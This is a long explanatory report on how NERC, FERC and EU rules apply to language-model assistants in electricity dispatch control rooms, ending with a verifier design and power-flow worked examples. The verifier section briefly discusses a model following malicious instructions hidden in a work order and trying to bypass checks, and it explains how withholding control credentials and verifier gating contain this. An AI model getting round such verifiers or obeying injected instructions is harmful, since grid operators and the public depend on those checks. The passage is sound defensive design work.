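Suppose a utility uses a hosted alarm assistant and applies the high-impact rules to its own gateway server, which sends alarms to the supplier and displays the summaries. CIP-010-4, the version in force, requires the utility to keep a baseline record of the server's operating system, commercial or open-source programs, custom software, open network ports and security patches.

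In June, the supplier replaces the model but keeps the same web address. The old model listed every predicted overload, but the new one writes shorter summaries that leave out overloads below 105 per cent of a line's rating. An operator reading them may think that the grid meets the N-1 rule when it does not.

None of the five baseline items on the gateway server has changed. The utility must check for baseline changes at least once every 35 days, and its next check finds none. CIP-010-4 would reveal the update only if the update also required a change on the utility's side, such as a new version of the gateway program. The checks could continue for years without finding the fault, and even a check that could detect it might come 35 days late, after operators at PJM had followed 10,080 sets of dispatch targets.

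Hosting the model locally would make the change visible, but the required tests would still miss the fault. If the utility lists the model file as installed software, it has to authorise a new one and update the baseline within 30 days. On a high-impact system it must also test the change before use where technically feasible. Those tests only have to show that the change does not weaken the security controls in CIP-005 and CIP-007, so the new model could pass them all and still leave out overloads.

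The next version, NERC's *CIP-010-5*, will replace the list of five items with a requirement that utilities authorise changes that alter the behaviour of cyber security controls "as defined by the Responsible Entity", meaning the utility. This gives the utility more freedom and suits systems that change often. NERC's examples include software updates, so replacing a local model file would probably still need authorisation. An update to a hosted model that affects only its advice probably would not, because advice such as an alarm summary is not a security control.

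| Change | CIP-010-4 | CIP-010-5 | Fixed version and repeat tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier replaces the hosted model | Not detected unless the utility's own software or ports change | Probably outside the rule | Detected if answers to the test cases change |
| Utility installs a new local model file | Covered if the baseline lists the file | Probably covered as a software update | Detected before use |
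| Engineer edits the model's standing instructions | Unclear, as they may count as custom software or as data | Covered if the edit alters a security control | Detected if the instructions are part of the fixed version |
| Staff add a new edition of an operating manual | Probably not covered | Probably not covered | Detected only if a test case depends on the manual |

A fixed model version would close part of this gap. If the utility runs the model on its own servers, it can record the model file's hash, a short code calculated from the file's contents that changes if anyone alters the file. If the supplier hosts the model, the utility has to rely on the supplier's version name and a contractual promise to keep the same model under that name. Even if the supplier keeps that promise, it might alter the instructions or filters around the model, and either change could affect the summaries.

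The utility could test the service as a whole by sending it the same saved alarms every day and comparing its answers with a list of facts that each summary must include. Suppose the saved alarms cover 200 cases, each with one overload. If the assistant mentions 199 overloads on Monday and 168 on Wednesday, the utility knows that something important has changed, even though it cannot inspect the supplier's computers. It can then return to the ordinary alarm list while the supplier investigates.

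The two measures work best together, because tests only find changes that affect the chosen cases, while a version notice alerts staff to an upcoming change. Suppliers eventually retire even fixed versions, so the contract should give the utility enough time to test the replacement while the old version is still available. CIP-010 does not require any of this, but its 35-day monitoring shows that NERC already expects utilities to look for unreported changes.

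### FERC's March 2026 order on virtualization

CIP-010-5 is one of 11 revised standards that FERC (2026) approved in Order No. 919 on 19 March. The revisions address virtualization, in which software creates several virtual computers on shared physical hardware. The older standards were written for systems that run on identifiable devices, so they are awkward to apply when a program can move between servers. The revised standards become mandatory on 1 July 2028, according to ReliabilityFirst's *RF Compliance Program Update Letter* (2026), although utilities may adopt them earlier.

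The revision would help a utility that wants to run a model on its own shared servers, because the definitions Texas RE describes let the utility classify a virtual machine separately from the hardware beneath it. A container, which packages a program with the files it needs, counts as software on the machine where it runs. An assistant in a container on the same virtual machine as the alarm program would therefore be classified as part of that machine. Giving the assistant its own virtual machine would make it easier to restrict and test separately.

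FERC was worried about how utilities would claim exceptions. Under the current rules, a utility that cannot meet certain requirements for technical reasons has to apply for approval and propose another form of protection. NERC wanted to replace this process with the phrase "per system capability", which would let a utility decide for itself that its equipment could not do what was required, choose an alternative and explain the decision if an auditor asked. The phrase would replace the current exception in nine requirements and be added to six that had none.

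NERC argued that the number of exceptions had been stable and would probably remain so. The Edison Electric Institute, a utility trade association, expected new technologies to need more exceptions. FERC agreed that the old process was slow and accepted the phrase, but found that the phrase lacked clear limits. It also pointed out that the duty to provide alternative protection appeared in NERC's filings but not in the standards.

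FERC therefore ordered NERC to write criteria for using the exception and to require reports from utilities that use it. NERC must also send FERC a yearly summary without company names. Each utility's report must explain why it needs the exception and what protection it uses instead. Utilities do not need advance approval to use the exception. FERC wanted the criteria ready for early adopters, who could begin six months after the order took effect on 26 May 2026.

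The exception could matter for language models because CIP-010-5 adds it to the 35-day monitoring requirement, which has no such exception in CIP-010-4. Suppose a supplier sells the model on a sealed server where the utility can't install monitoring software. The utility might claim that the server is incapable of the required monitoring and run daily tests instead. That arrangement could be reasonable, and FERC could at least see how common it was. The claim would be much weaker if the server could report changes but the supplier had disabled that function.

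Order No. 919 doesn't settle how cybersecurity rules apply to cloud-hosted models. GE Vernova, a grid software supplier, asked FERC to address cloud deployment, but FERC replied that the subject was outside the proceeding.

### The Roadmap and the cloud project

NERC is writing rules for cloud services in a separate project, 2023-09. In January 2026, NERC's *Critical Infrastructure Protection Roadmap* (2026) recommended raising the project's priority from medium to high. The Roadmap found that the grid's technology had changed faster than the CIP standards, and that most of the technology used to operate the grid now fell outside the medium- and high-impact rules. An attacker could cause a large disturbance by combining small intrusions into many such systems. A faulty update to a hosted model might create a similar risk without an attacker if dozens of small utilities received it on the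 same day.

Artificial intelligence was a fairly low priority in the survey behind the Roadmap. Supply-chain risk ranked first, compromise of a cloud environment eighth and attacks on AI tools eighteenth, according to *CIP Roadmap*, a presentation by a NERC manager (Buchanan, 2026). None of the recommendations he listed is specific to AI. The survey drew 88 responses in July 2025, before the agent incidents of 2026, so the same people might well answer differently now.

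The cloud project's drafting team first tried to fit cloud services into the existing standards, adding one new cloud-specific standard. It dropped that approach in August 2025 because the changes were too extensive. Folkerth (2026), a member of the team, explains the basic difficulty in *Project 2023-09 Risk Management for Third-Party Cloud Services*: rules about devices cannot be applied to a service whose devices the customer never sees. The team is now writing a parallel "100-series" of standards, such as a CIP-105 alongside CIP-005. A utility could keep a system without cloud components under the existing standards but would have to use the new series for any system with them.

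The new standards would set objectives, and each utility would write a security plan explaining how it meets them. For a hosted assistant, the plan could include the fixed version and repeat tests described above. Much of the evidence would still belong to the supplier. In *Rethinking CIP Compliance for Cloud and Emerging Technologies* (2026), the law firm Morgan Lewis expects contracts to become more important for this reason. It suggests terms on audit rights, log retention, incident notices, subcontractors and openness about changes. A utility can negotiate these terms now, and the term on openness about changes would directly address the silent model update.

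Drafts of CIP-102, 103, 105 and 113 were open for informal comment from 8 July to 21 August 2026, according to HSI's *NERC CIP 100 Series* (2026). They keep the 15-minute test but apply it to "cyber services or systems", so a hosted model could be in scope without anyone having to identify the servers it runs on. Alrich supports keeping the test but objects that the drafts don't define "cyber service" or "cyber system". An auditor might treat a hosted assistant as one service, while the utility counts the model, the document search and the program that receives EMS data separately. The two could then disagree about which parts the utility has to protect, much as utilities and auditors argued for years over the word "programmable" in the current standards.

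The timetable has slipped. In March 2026 the team planned to request permission for a first ballot in September, and in April Morgan Lewis reported a goal of finishing by the end of 2027. By August, Alrich had reported that voting would not begin before early 2027, and he thought the standards were unlikely to take effect before 2030. Until they do, a utility whose hosted model meets the 15-minute test must apply device rules to computers it does not control.

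## European operating rules and the EU AI Act

In the European Union, two kinds of law apply to a language model in a control room. Electricity regulations bind the system operator, much as NERC's standards do in North America. The AI Act is a product-safety law that covers the whole economy, and most of its duties fall on the provider, usually the company that supplies the AI system. Neither requires a system operator to get a regulator's permission before using a model-based assistant.

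### Who decides in Europe

European system operators draft many of their own common methods, and regulators approve them. The operators work through ENTSO-E, the European Network of Transmission System Operators for Electricity, which cannot approve the methods. Proposals that cover the whole EU go to ACER, the EU Agency for the Cooperation of Energy Regulators. National regulators decide jointly on regional proposals, or ACER decides if they cannot agree. Matters within one country go to that country's regulator.

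These approvals cover methods, such as how neighbouring system operators exchange grid models or agree on redispatch (changing plants' output to relieve an overloaded line). ACER approved the method for coordinating security analysis in 2019 but does not license the software that performs the analysis. In November 2025, ENTSO-E asked the European Commission for "certification mechanisms to close current compliance gaps", which suggests that Europe has no general licence for dispatch software. Individual countries can add their own checks, as Ireland does with its dispatch audits.

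An assistant might still need approval indirectly. If a language model replaced a calculation that an approved regional method describes, the system operators would probably have to amend the method and resubmit it for approval. A model that only explained the calculation's result would leave the method unchanged.

### The System Operation Guideline

Regulation 2017/1485, usually called the System Operation Guideline, is binding law despite its name. Each system operator must set security limits for every element of its grid, covering voltage, short-circuit current and the current that equipment can carry without overheating, including any overload it can tolerate briefly. A line can therefore have two correct current ratings, one for continuous use and one for brief overloads. If an assistant describes a flow as "within limits", its output should specify which limit applies and how long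 the flow can continue.

System operators must run contingency analysis on both forecast and real-time data, and keep flows within limits after any failure on their contingency lists. A short overload after a failure is acceptable if the operator has prepared a remedy and can carry it out in time. In the two-line example, suppose each 200 MW line can carry 240 MW for 15 minutes. The city could then take 240 MW from the distant plant instead of 200 MW, saving $1,200 an hour, as long as the operator had a plan to shift 40 MW to the city plant within 15 minutes of a line failure.

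A language model could draft that plan, but the grid's security would then depend on that draft. If the city plant can add only 2 MW a minute, it gains 30 MW in the time available and the surviving line is still overloaded. A verifier that calculated only the flows immediately after the failure would miss this, so it would also need to check how fast the plants can respond.

The regulation also requires the tools for monitoring the grid, estimating its state and analysing its security to be available, reliable and redundant. An assistant would probably count as one of these tools, and need a backup, if control-room operators used it to decide which failures were dangerous, but probably not if it only explained the results. Each system operator must have a continuity plan for the loss of critical tools, review it every year and update it after any significant change to those tools. The plan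 would be a good place to record how staff will work without the assistant, and a new version of the model would be a good reason to update it.

European system operators certify their own control-room staff, whereas NERC runs a central programme. Staff need a certificate to work unsupervised in real-time operation, and it normally lasts no more than five years. Training has to cover the systems that staff use, so it would have to include an LLM assistant. As in North America, the rules do not limit how much of the work a certified person may leave to software.

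System operators must also analyse security together, from a year ahead to within the day, because a change in one country alters flows in others. Regional coordination centres can issue joint actions, which a system operator must carry out unless they would break its own security limits. An operator that refuses must give detailed reasons, so a model's recommendation to refuse would need a power-flow result to support it.

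An accident on 4 November 2006 shows why this coordination matters. Staff at E.ON Netz, a German system operator, tried to relieve a heavily loaded line by connecting two parts of a substation. They relied on experience, without calculating the effect or consulting the neighbouring system operator, whose equipment at the other end of the line had a lower limit. The current rose instead of falling, and the line tripped. The continental grid split into three parts, and more than 15 million households lost power. A language model could suggest a switching action that seemed just as plausible. A verifier would need a grid model that included the neighbouring operator's network and its limits to catch the error.

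### The electricity cybersecurity code

Regulation 2024/1366 sets cybersecurity rules for cross-border electricity flows. It starts from business processes, whereas NERC's CIP standards start from devices. It uses an index to rank processes by how much harm a cyberattack on each could do, with one threshold for high-impact processes and a second for critical-impact processes. An organisation must draw a perimeter around the assets it needs for these processes and apply stricter controls to those needed for critical-impact processes.

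An assistant's classification therefore depends on whether the control room needs it for one of these processes. This suits a hosted model better than NERC's 15-minute test does, because nobody has to identify which server the model runs on. As with that test, though, the classification could change if staff came to depend on the assistant.

The code includes controls on suppliers and requires organisations to report serious cyberattacks within four hours. That deadline would not normally apply to a supplier's faulty model update, because the update is not an attack. Much also depends on detailed common controls, which the code leaves to system operators and distribution companies to draft and national authorities to approve.

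### When the AI Act treats a grid tool as high-risk

The AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) reserves its heaviest duties for "high-risk" systems, which under Annex III include AI intended as a safety component in the management and operation of electricity supply. Dispatch is clearly part of that work, so the main difficulty is deciding what counts as a safety component.

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed the definition of a safety component with effect from 27 July 2026. A component now qualifies if it is intended to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. The regulation excludes systems used solely for non-safety aspects of functions such as user assistance, optimisation or convenience, unless their failure would endanger health and safety.

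These categories are hard to separate in dispatch, which minimises cost while keeping the grid within its N-1 limits. A provider could describe the same redispatch adviser as a way to save money or as a way to prevent overloads. The description matters because the provider's instructions, documentation and marketing define the intended purpose, and the provider makes the first classification itself. But the provider cannot avoid the second part of the definition this way, because it depends on the consequences of failure.

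The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) add the condition that a grid tool is high-risk only if the organisation using it has been identified by its country as critical under the Critical Entities Resilience Directive. National system operators are obvious candidates. They do not have to tell a supplier their status, which may be confidential, and can instead write the AI Act's requirements into the contract.

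If the provider of a general-purpose chatbot presents it as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the European Commission would treat those uses as part of the chatbot's intended purpose. A single exclusion in the terms of service is not enough if the sales material shows the product advising a control room.

### The Commission's electricity examples

The guidelines are still a draft, which the Commission published on 19 May 2026 and opened for comments until 23 July. The Florence School of Regulation's *The AI Act in the electricity sector* gives the end of 2026 as the expected date for the final text. Even that version will not be binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act.

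The draft also predates the new definition of a safety component. In the draft, the European Commission counts a system as a safety component only if it directly protects the infrastructure's physical integrity, for example by detecting danger, preventing damage or supervising another safety system. Software that only informs or optimises does not qualify. This reading gives little effect to the second part of the definition, under which a system can qualify because its failure would be dangerous. The 2026 amendment repeats that part in a separate paragraph, so the Commission may find its narrow reading harder to defend in the final version.

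Two of the electricity examples are difficult to reconcile. One describes a high-risk system that detects anomalies in grid data to support decisions about "power load distribution, grid stability, or shutdown procedures". The other describes a system that detects such anomalies for a human operator to check, and excludes it from the high-risk category. A language model that groups alarms and explains them to a control-room operator fits both descriptions.

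The Commission also excludes a tool that predicts outages and warns the control centre, partly because a false warning does not create an outage. That is reasonable for false alarms but does not address missed ones. FirstEnergy's operators were in trouble in August 2003 because warnings had stopped. The exclusion is more convincing where the control room has other warnings that its staff still use, and the Commission describes the tool as one of several safety measures.

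In transport, the Commission classes a real-time translation tool as high-risk if staff need it to communicate between a control centre and drivers. A model that translated operating instructions between two countries' grid control rooms would do a similar job, so it could be high-risk even if it couldn't operate any equipment.

According to the draft, providers should also consider whether a backup system would prevent the harm. This could help the case for the design in which a verifier blocks unsafe actions. That case would be weak if the verifier and the model relied on the same faulty measurements, or if the verifier checked an action but the operator relied on a misleading explanation of it.

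### Four narrow exceptions

Article 6(3) exempts some systems that serve an Annex III use but do not materially influence decisions. The first exception is for narrow procedural tasks, such as sorting maintenance requests by substation. Ranking the requests by urgency would not qualify, because it involves judgement. Another exception covers tools that improve finished human work. A program that flagged a contradiction in a completed switching order might qualify, but one that proposed a substantially different order would not.

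The Act also exempts tools that compare completed decisions with past patterns, if they do not replace or influence the human assessment without proper review. A utility might use one to find redispatches that differed from its usual practice. The last exemption, for preparatory tasks, could cover a tool that finds the relevant page of an operating manual, since it supplies general information. It could not cover a tool that recommends that a particular plant raise its output by 30 MW, because the European Commission does not regard a specific recommendation as preparatory.

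An agent cannot gain an exemption by dividing a decision into small steps. If one module retrieves data, another ranks the options and a third drafts the instruction, the Commission would assess them as one system. The law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* argues more broadly that a tool that directly protects infrastructure is unlikely to be minor enough for any exemption. A provider that relies on an exemption must still document its reasons and register the system.

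Tools that profile people can never use these exemptions. An assistant in a high-risk category might lose an exemption if it also scored individual operators on how carefully they checked its advice, even though the scores could be useful for training.

### Classifying three dispatch tools

Demand forecasting is the easiest case because the Commission's draft lists it as outside the high-risk category. The draft also excludes forecasts of imbalances between supply and demand. The Commission accepts that errors in these forecasts could affect grid stability, but considers the link to harm too indirect. Such a forecast would be harder to exclude if it automatically triggered an emergency action.

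It is less clear whether a tool that advises on redispatch is high-risk. It supports decisions about load distribution and grid stability, as does the Commission's example of a high-risk system, and its purpose includes keeping lines within their limits. Requiring human approval does not take it out of Annex III, although an independent check might help show that its failure would not endanger anyone. A provider would be wise to treat it as high-risk until the final guidelines settle the question.

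An automatic switching agent almost certainly qualifies, because it could kill someone if it reconnected a line while a crew was working on it. Describing it as a cost-cutting tool would not change this.

| Tool | Likely classification | What could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Demand forecast | Not high-risk | Using it to trigger protective action automatically |
| Redispatch adviser | Uncertain, but safer to treat as high-risk | The final guidelines, or strong evidence that an independent backup prevents harm |
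| Automatic switching agent | High-risk | Removing its ability to operate equipment, which would make it an adviser |

### What a high-risk provider must do

The provider of a high-risk system must identify the risks of normal use and foreseeable misuse, reduce them, and test the system against metrics chosen in advance. For a redispatch adviser, useful metrics would include the share of overloads it misses and the share of its proposals that break the N-1 rule. Operators approving proposals without reading them is a foreseeable misuse, so the provider would have to plan for it.

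Training, validation and test data must be relevant and sufficiently representative. A company that builds an adviser on a commercial language model usually cannot inspect most of the model's training data, but it can control its own fine-tuning examples and test cases. These should include storms and multiple outages, even though such events are rare in operating records.

The technical documentation must explain how the system works, how the provider tested it and what its limits are. The system must also keep automatic logs. The provider must give users instructions that state the system's expected accuracy and the conditions that could reduce it.

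The people overseeing the system must be able to understand its limits, reject its output and stop it. The Act specifically mentions automation bias. Given the experiments on that bias, a provider that offered only an "approve" button would have trouble showing that oversight was effective.

The Act requires accuracy "appropriate" for the purpose but sets no minimum. An adviser that missed one overload in 1,000 might be acceptable only if staff also saw the original contingency results. The provider makes the first judgement about what is acceptable. It must also make the system robust against faults such as missing or outdated measurements, and protect it from attempts to manipulate the model through its inputs.

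The provider of an electricity system under Annex III assesses the system's conformity itself, signs a declaration, applies the CE mark and registers the system at national level. Under Annex III, outside bodies assess only biometric systems, which is consistent with the European Parliament and Council's new list of codes for designating such bodies. National authorities can later inspect the evidence for the provider's assessment, and most breaches carry fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. National authorities also supervise grid systems for which one company supplies both the model and the application, which the EU's AI Office would otherwise supervise.

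Self-assessment would be easier with agreed technical standards, because a system that meets an official harmonised standard gets a presumption of conformity. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, lists only one such standard so far, on quality management. That standard covers how a provider organises its work and would not set an acceptable number of missed overloads for a system operator.

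A substantial modification requires a new assessment. Replacing the language model would probably count as one, unless the provider had planned for the change and assessed it in advance. This rule is stricter than NERC's configuration rules, but the provider still has to notice when a hosted model changes.

### When the system operator becomes the provider

A system operator that builds a high-risk assistant for its own use is both provider and user under the Act. It can also become the provider by giving a general-purpose chatbot a high-risk role that the original supplier did not intend. In that case, the amended Act requires the original supplier to share technical documentation and known failure modes and give access for testing.

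The supplier can avoid this duty by clearly stating that nobody may turn its product into a high-risk system. A system operator that ignored the restriction would have to demonstrate the accuracy of a model it could not properly examine. Buying a model openly for use in a high-risk system is safer, because the Act then requires a written agreement on the information, technical access and help that the supplier will provide.

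### The deferral to December 2027

The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems listed in Annex III were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council deferred them to 2 December 2027 because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Until then, a system operator can introduce even an automatic switching agent without meeting these duties, although the electricity rules still apply.

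Systems already in use on that date remain exempt until their design changes significantly, though those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The exemption applies to the type and model, so once one unit is lawfully in service, the supplier can continue to sell identical ones. This gives companies a reason to install systems before the deadline, but a utility that replaced an ageing language model in 2029 would probably have to comply then.

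### How much should the Act cover?

Eurelectric, the association of Europe's electricity industry, wants the high-risk category to cover only AI that directly affects safety components. Eurelectric (2025) warned in a consultation response that documentation and logging requirements could make some projects uneconomic and force companies to shut down useful algorithms. Safety could suffer if a utility abandoned a good forecast to avoid paperwork. The argument is weaker for a redispatch adviser, because a system operator would need much of the same evidence to decide whether to trust it.

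Eurelectric also asked whether a company that uses its own high-risk system would have to assess the system's effects on fundamental rights. Article 27 exempts critical-infrastructure systems from that assessment, so a dispatch tool would not need one.

Other critics think the category is already too narrow. The Florence School of Regulation reports concern that it may leave out demand-side management, in which software adjusts customers' electricity use. This concern is reasonable because small devices can have a large combined effect. If one program switched on 100,000 heat pumps that each draw 3 kW, demand would rise by 300 MW, as much as the city uses in the two-line example.

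VDE ETG, the power engineering society within the German technical association VDE, also wants tighter definitions, but it focuses more on how engineers should introduce AI. Its background paper, described in *Better management of complexity in the power grid with AI* (2025), proposes a four-stage model for grid control that draws on established practices in technical safety management, information security and software development. VDE ETG's managing director, Ralf Petri, called for clear requirements, verifiable development, robust testing and controlled operation.

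The software part follows the V-model, in which engineers divide the requirements for the whole system into requirements for smaller parts, then test the parts, and finally the whole, against those requirements. This suits a verifier better than a language model, whose parts have no individual requirements to test. VDE ETG sees a use for programs such as ChatGPT in retrieving internal documents and technical rules, where staff can compare the answer with the source.

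*Evaluation of the impact of the AI act on transmission system operators* (Pisz-Weglarz, 2025) tries to give system operators a more practical way to classify their tools. It rates the importance of the operation first, then the safety role of the AI within it, so a document search tool could remain a minor concern even in a critical operation. The thesis includes a case study of Austrian Power Grid. It also divides the compliance work between grid specialists and IT staff, which makes sense because neither group could judge a redispatch adviser alone.

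Heymann, Huang and colleagues, in *AI systems in the energy sector*, propose ranking systems instead of relying on one high-risk label. They compare six transmission tools in pairs, using yes-or-no criteria such as whether the model is explainable and whether it retrains itself during use. Regulators or companies choose how much each criterion matters. When the researchers varied these weights, two of the six systems had some chance of moving one place, but it was below 20 per cent. A stable ranking could help a regulator decide which tools to inspect first, but it could not show whether any of them was safe enough to use.

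ENTSO-E supports AI in grid operation but asks for safety standards that make the tools auditable, and for ways to ensure that AI assists human operators without displacing their oversight. It also wants simulators where operators can train and test AI tools.

ENTSO-E also asks for clear liability rules for AI in control rooms. The EU withdrew a proposed directive on AI liability. Its revised product liability law now covers software, but the Florence School of Regulation notes that damage to the electricity network can fall outside it. If a system operator lost a transformer because a supplier's model gave bad advice, its claim would then depend on national law and its contract with the supplier. Neighbouring operators using the same model could therefore have very different chances of recovering their losses.

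## How a verifier checks a language model's proposed actions

NERC's standards and the AI Act both make someone responsible for a dispatch assistant, but neither prescribes how to build one. *Agreement Is Not Assurance* (Xia, 2026) describes researchers as having converged on an arrangement in which the language model proposes an action and a verifier decides whether it can go ahead. This could suit a regulator too, because nobody has to predict what the model will propose.

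### One action from proposal to release

If contingency analysis shows that losing one line would overload another, an assistant might propose lowering a generator's output. It has to express this as a command from a fixed list. The prototype in *TwinGridShield* (Rafy, 2026) has four commands: change a generator's output, open a line, disconnect a fraction of the demand at one location, or do nothing. The assistant cannot change the setting of a protective relay, for example, because the list has no such command.

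The verifier first checks that the command names a real generator, gives an output within the permitted range, and has no missing fields. Mylonas, Foti and Varvarigos (2026), in *A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin*, tested a similar check on a simulated copy of the Greek transmission grid. When they switched it off, 18 of 36 malformed requests got through to the software behind it.

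A well-formed command can still be dangerous, so the verifier next copies the grid's current state, applies the command to the copy and runs a power-flow calculation. It compares each line's flow with the line's normal rating and each generator's output with its range. It then runs contingency analysis, simulating each listed failure on the copy and comparing the resulting flows with the lines' emergency ratings. Control rooms already have software for these calculations, so the verifier can run it again with the proposed action included.

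If every check passes, the command goes to the control-room operator with the calculated flows. In Rafy's prototype it goes straight to the control interface, which would suit only a model with permission to act automatically. If any check fails, the verifier rejects the command and lists the limits the command would break. The model can use that list to draft another proposal, which has to pass all the checks from the beginning.

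The grid may change while the operator is deciding. In the Greek system, an approval covers one action with exactly the settings shown, can be used only once, and expires after 300 seconds by default. PJM's dispatch interval is equally long, so a dispatch verifier should also repeat its calculation when the operator approves the action.

The model must not be able to bypass these checks, so only the program behind the verifier holds the control credentials (the passwords or keys that the equipment accepts). A command also stays blocked if the verifier fails, such as when a calculation does not finish or an important measurement is missing. The Greek system similarly reports an unsolved case as unavailable instead of reporting zero violations.

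The verifier should block only the model's commands. An operator who needs to disconnect demand in an emergency, as FirstEnergy's operators needed to in 2003, must be able to do so even if the verifier has crashed.

### The release rule and its guarantee

The whole procedure fits in one formula, which has the same form as Rafy's:

$$
R(x,a)=
\begin{cases}
1 & \text{if } a\in\mathcal{A} \text{ and } \hat f(x,a)\in\mathcal{S}\\
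0 & \text{otherwise}
\end{cases}
$$

Here $x$ is the estimated state of the grid, $a$ is the proposed command, and $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of valid commands. $\hat f$ is the power-flow program's prediction of the state after the command, and $\mathcal{S}$ is the safe set, which contains all states that respect the limits. The verifier releases the command only if $R=1$.

Most of the engineering judgement goes into defining the safe set. For a grid that follows the N-1 rule, it can reuse the limits from the dispatch problem:

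$$
\mathcal{S}=\left\{x:\;
P_g^{\min}\le P_g\le P_g^{\max},\;\;
|F_\ell|\le F_\ell^{\max},\;\;
|F_\ell^{k}|\le E_\ell^{\max}
\;\text{ for all } g,\ell,k\right\}
$$

The three conditions cover generator outputs, line flows with everything in service, and line flows after each failure $k$. A real safe set would also include voltage limits and require the grid to stay connected. Rafy's prototype checks for disconnected sections and limits how much demand a command can cut off, but its safe set does not include contingencies.

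The rule gives a guarantee: no released command takes the grid outside the safe set. It depends on three assumptions:

1. Every command passes through the verifier.
2. The equipment executes only commands that the verifier has released.
3. The prediction is exact for every quantity in the safe set.

The proof uses the fact that the verifier releases a command only if the predicted state is in $\mathcal{S}$. If the prediction is exact, the real state will also be in $\mathcal{S}$. By the first two assumptions, no command can reach the equipment without going through the verifier.

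The proof does not depend on the language model, so the guarantee would hold even if the model were error-prone or followed malicious instructions hidden in a work order. It would also hold if a supplier replaced a hosted model without notice, a change that could go undetected under NERC's configuration rules.

A utility can gather good evidence for the first two assumptions by examining account permissions and network connections, then trying to send commands by other routes. The third assumption never holds exactly, because measurements and line ratings always contain some error. Rafy found that the prototype released unsafe actions when its ratings were too high. The guarantee also covers only the quantities in the safe set. If the set has no voltage limits, a released command can still cause a voltage problem.

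### DC and AC power flow

The choice of power-flow method determines which of these quantities a verifier can predict. In an alternating-current grid, power moves along a line because the voltage at one end is slightly ahead of the voltage at the other in its cycle. Engineers measure this difference in timing as an angle. For a line between nodes $i$ and $j$ with negligible resistance, the flow is

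$$
F_{ij}=\frac{V_iV_j}{x_{ij}}\sin(\theta_i-\theta_j)
$$

where $V$ is the voltage at each end as a fraction of its nominal value, $\theta$ is its angle and $x_{ij}$ is the line's reactance, the main form of opposition to alternating current on a high-voltage line.

DC power flow simplifies this formula. It ignores resistance, sets every voltage to its nominal value of 1 and assumes that the angles are small enough for the sine to equal the angle itself:

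$$
F_{ij}\approx\frac{\theta_i-\theta_j}{x_{ij}}
$$

DC power flow is named for its resemblance to a direct-current circuit, although it describes an alternating-current grid. Its equations are linear, so a computer can solve them directly, and a connected grid always has exactly one solution. In Rafy's tests on a grid with 14 nodes, a complete check took a median of 0.18 milliseconds.

AC power flow keeps the voltages. It also keeps reactive power, which moves back and forth between equipment and the grid and helps maintain voltage but delivers no net energy. Each node then has two equations, one for active power $P_i$ and one for reactive power $Q_i$:

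$$
\begin{aligned}
P_i &= V_i\sum_j V_j\left(G_{ij}\cos\theta_{ij}+B_{ij}\sin\theta_{ij}\right)\\
Q_i &= V_i\sum_j V_j\left(G_{ij}\sin\theta_{ij}-B_{ij}\cos\theta_{ij}\right)
\end{aligned}
$$

Here $\theta_{ij}$ is the angle difference, and $G_{ij}$ and $B_{ij}$ describe how easily current passes between the nodes. The equations have no direct solution, so the program guesses the voltages and angles, calculates how far the resulting power is from the required values, improves the guess and repeats, usually for only a few rounds. If the guesses don't converge, the verifier should refuse the action.

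Approving a switching action or a large redispatch on a DC power flow result alone is risky. DC power flow assumes that every voltage is exactly nominal, so it cannot detect a voltage outside its limits, which are often 0.95 and 1.05 of nominal. It also leaves out reactive power, which uses part of a line's capacity. Suppose a line rated at 130 megavolt-amperes (MVA) carries 126.7 MW of real power and 40 megavars of reactive power. DC power flow shows the line within its rating, but its total loading is $\sqrt{126.7^2+40^2}$, or about 133 MVA, which is above the rating.

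This problem arose when Chehade and Zhu tested a fine-tuned model on wildfire shutoffs. The model had learned from plans that a DC optimiser produced, and 6.7 per cent of its own plans failed in the AC calculation. A verifier can use DC power flow to reject bad proposals quickly, but it should check a proposal with AC power flow before releasing it.

Both methods describe a grid in steady state. Checking whether generators stay synchronised in the first seconds after a fault requires a dynamic simulation. *PowerAgentBench-Dyn* (Zhang, Pomarico and colleagues, 2026) provides a separate set of test problems for this.

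### A worked example with three buses

Suppose a grid has three buses, or network nodes, connected in a triangle by lines of equal reactance. Bus 1 has a cheap generator, bus 2 has an expensive one, and bus 3 supplies a city with 200 MW of demand. Lines 1–3 and 2–3 each have a normal rating of 130 MW and an emergency rating of 220 MW. Line 1–2 has a normal rating of 100 MW and an emergency rating of 150 MW.

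A language model asked to reduce costs proposes 180 MW from generator 1 and 20 MW from generator 2. Power from bus 1 can reach the city directly or through bus 2. The second route has twice the reactance, so it takes half as much power, which means that two-thirds goes directly and one-third goes the long way. The same applies to power from bus 2. DC power flow therefore gives

$$
\begin{aligned}
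F_{13} &= \tfrac23(180)+\tfrac13(20)=126.7\text{ MW}\\
F_{23} &= \tfrac13(180)+\tfrac23(20)=73.3\text{ MW}\\
F_{12} &= \tfrac13(180)-\tfrac13(20)=53.3\text{ MW}
\end{aligned}
$$

All three flows are within the normal ratings, so the proposal passes the first test. The verifier then removes each line in turn. Its results for this proposal and a later one are below, with flows in megawatts for lines 1–3, 2–3 and 1–2 in that order:

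| Case | Generators at 180 and 20 MW | Generators at 140 and 60 MW | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| All lines in service | 126.7, 73.3, 53.3 | 113.3, 86.7, 26.7 | 130, 130, 100 |
| Line 1–3 fails | 0, 200, **180** | 0, 200, 140 | 220, 220, 150 |
| Line 2–3 fails | 200, 0, 20 | 200, 0, 60 | 220, 220, 150 |
| Line 1–2 fails | 180, 20, 0 | 140, 60, 0 | 220, 220, 150 |

If line 1–3 fails, all 180 MW from generator 1 must flow through line 1–2, which has an emergency limit of 150 MW. The verifier rejects the action and reports this overload as the reason. It would have approved the action if it had tested only the normal state.

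The reason for the refusal shows that generator 1 must stay at or below 150 MW. The model next proposes 140 MW from generator 1 and 60 MW from generator 2, and every line passes in every case. Losing a generator is also safe, provided the other can supply the full 200 MW. The remaining generator's direct line to the city would carry 133.3 MW and the other two lines 66.7 MW each, all within the emergency ratings.

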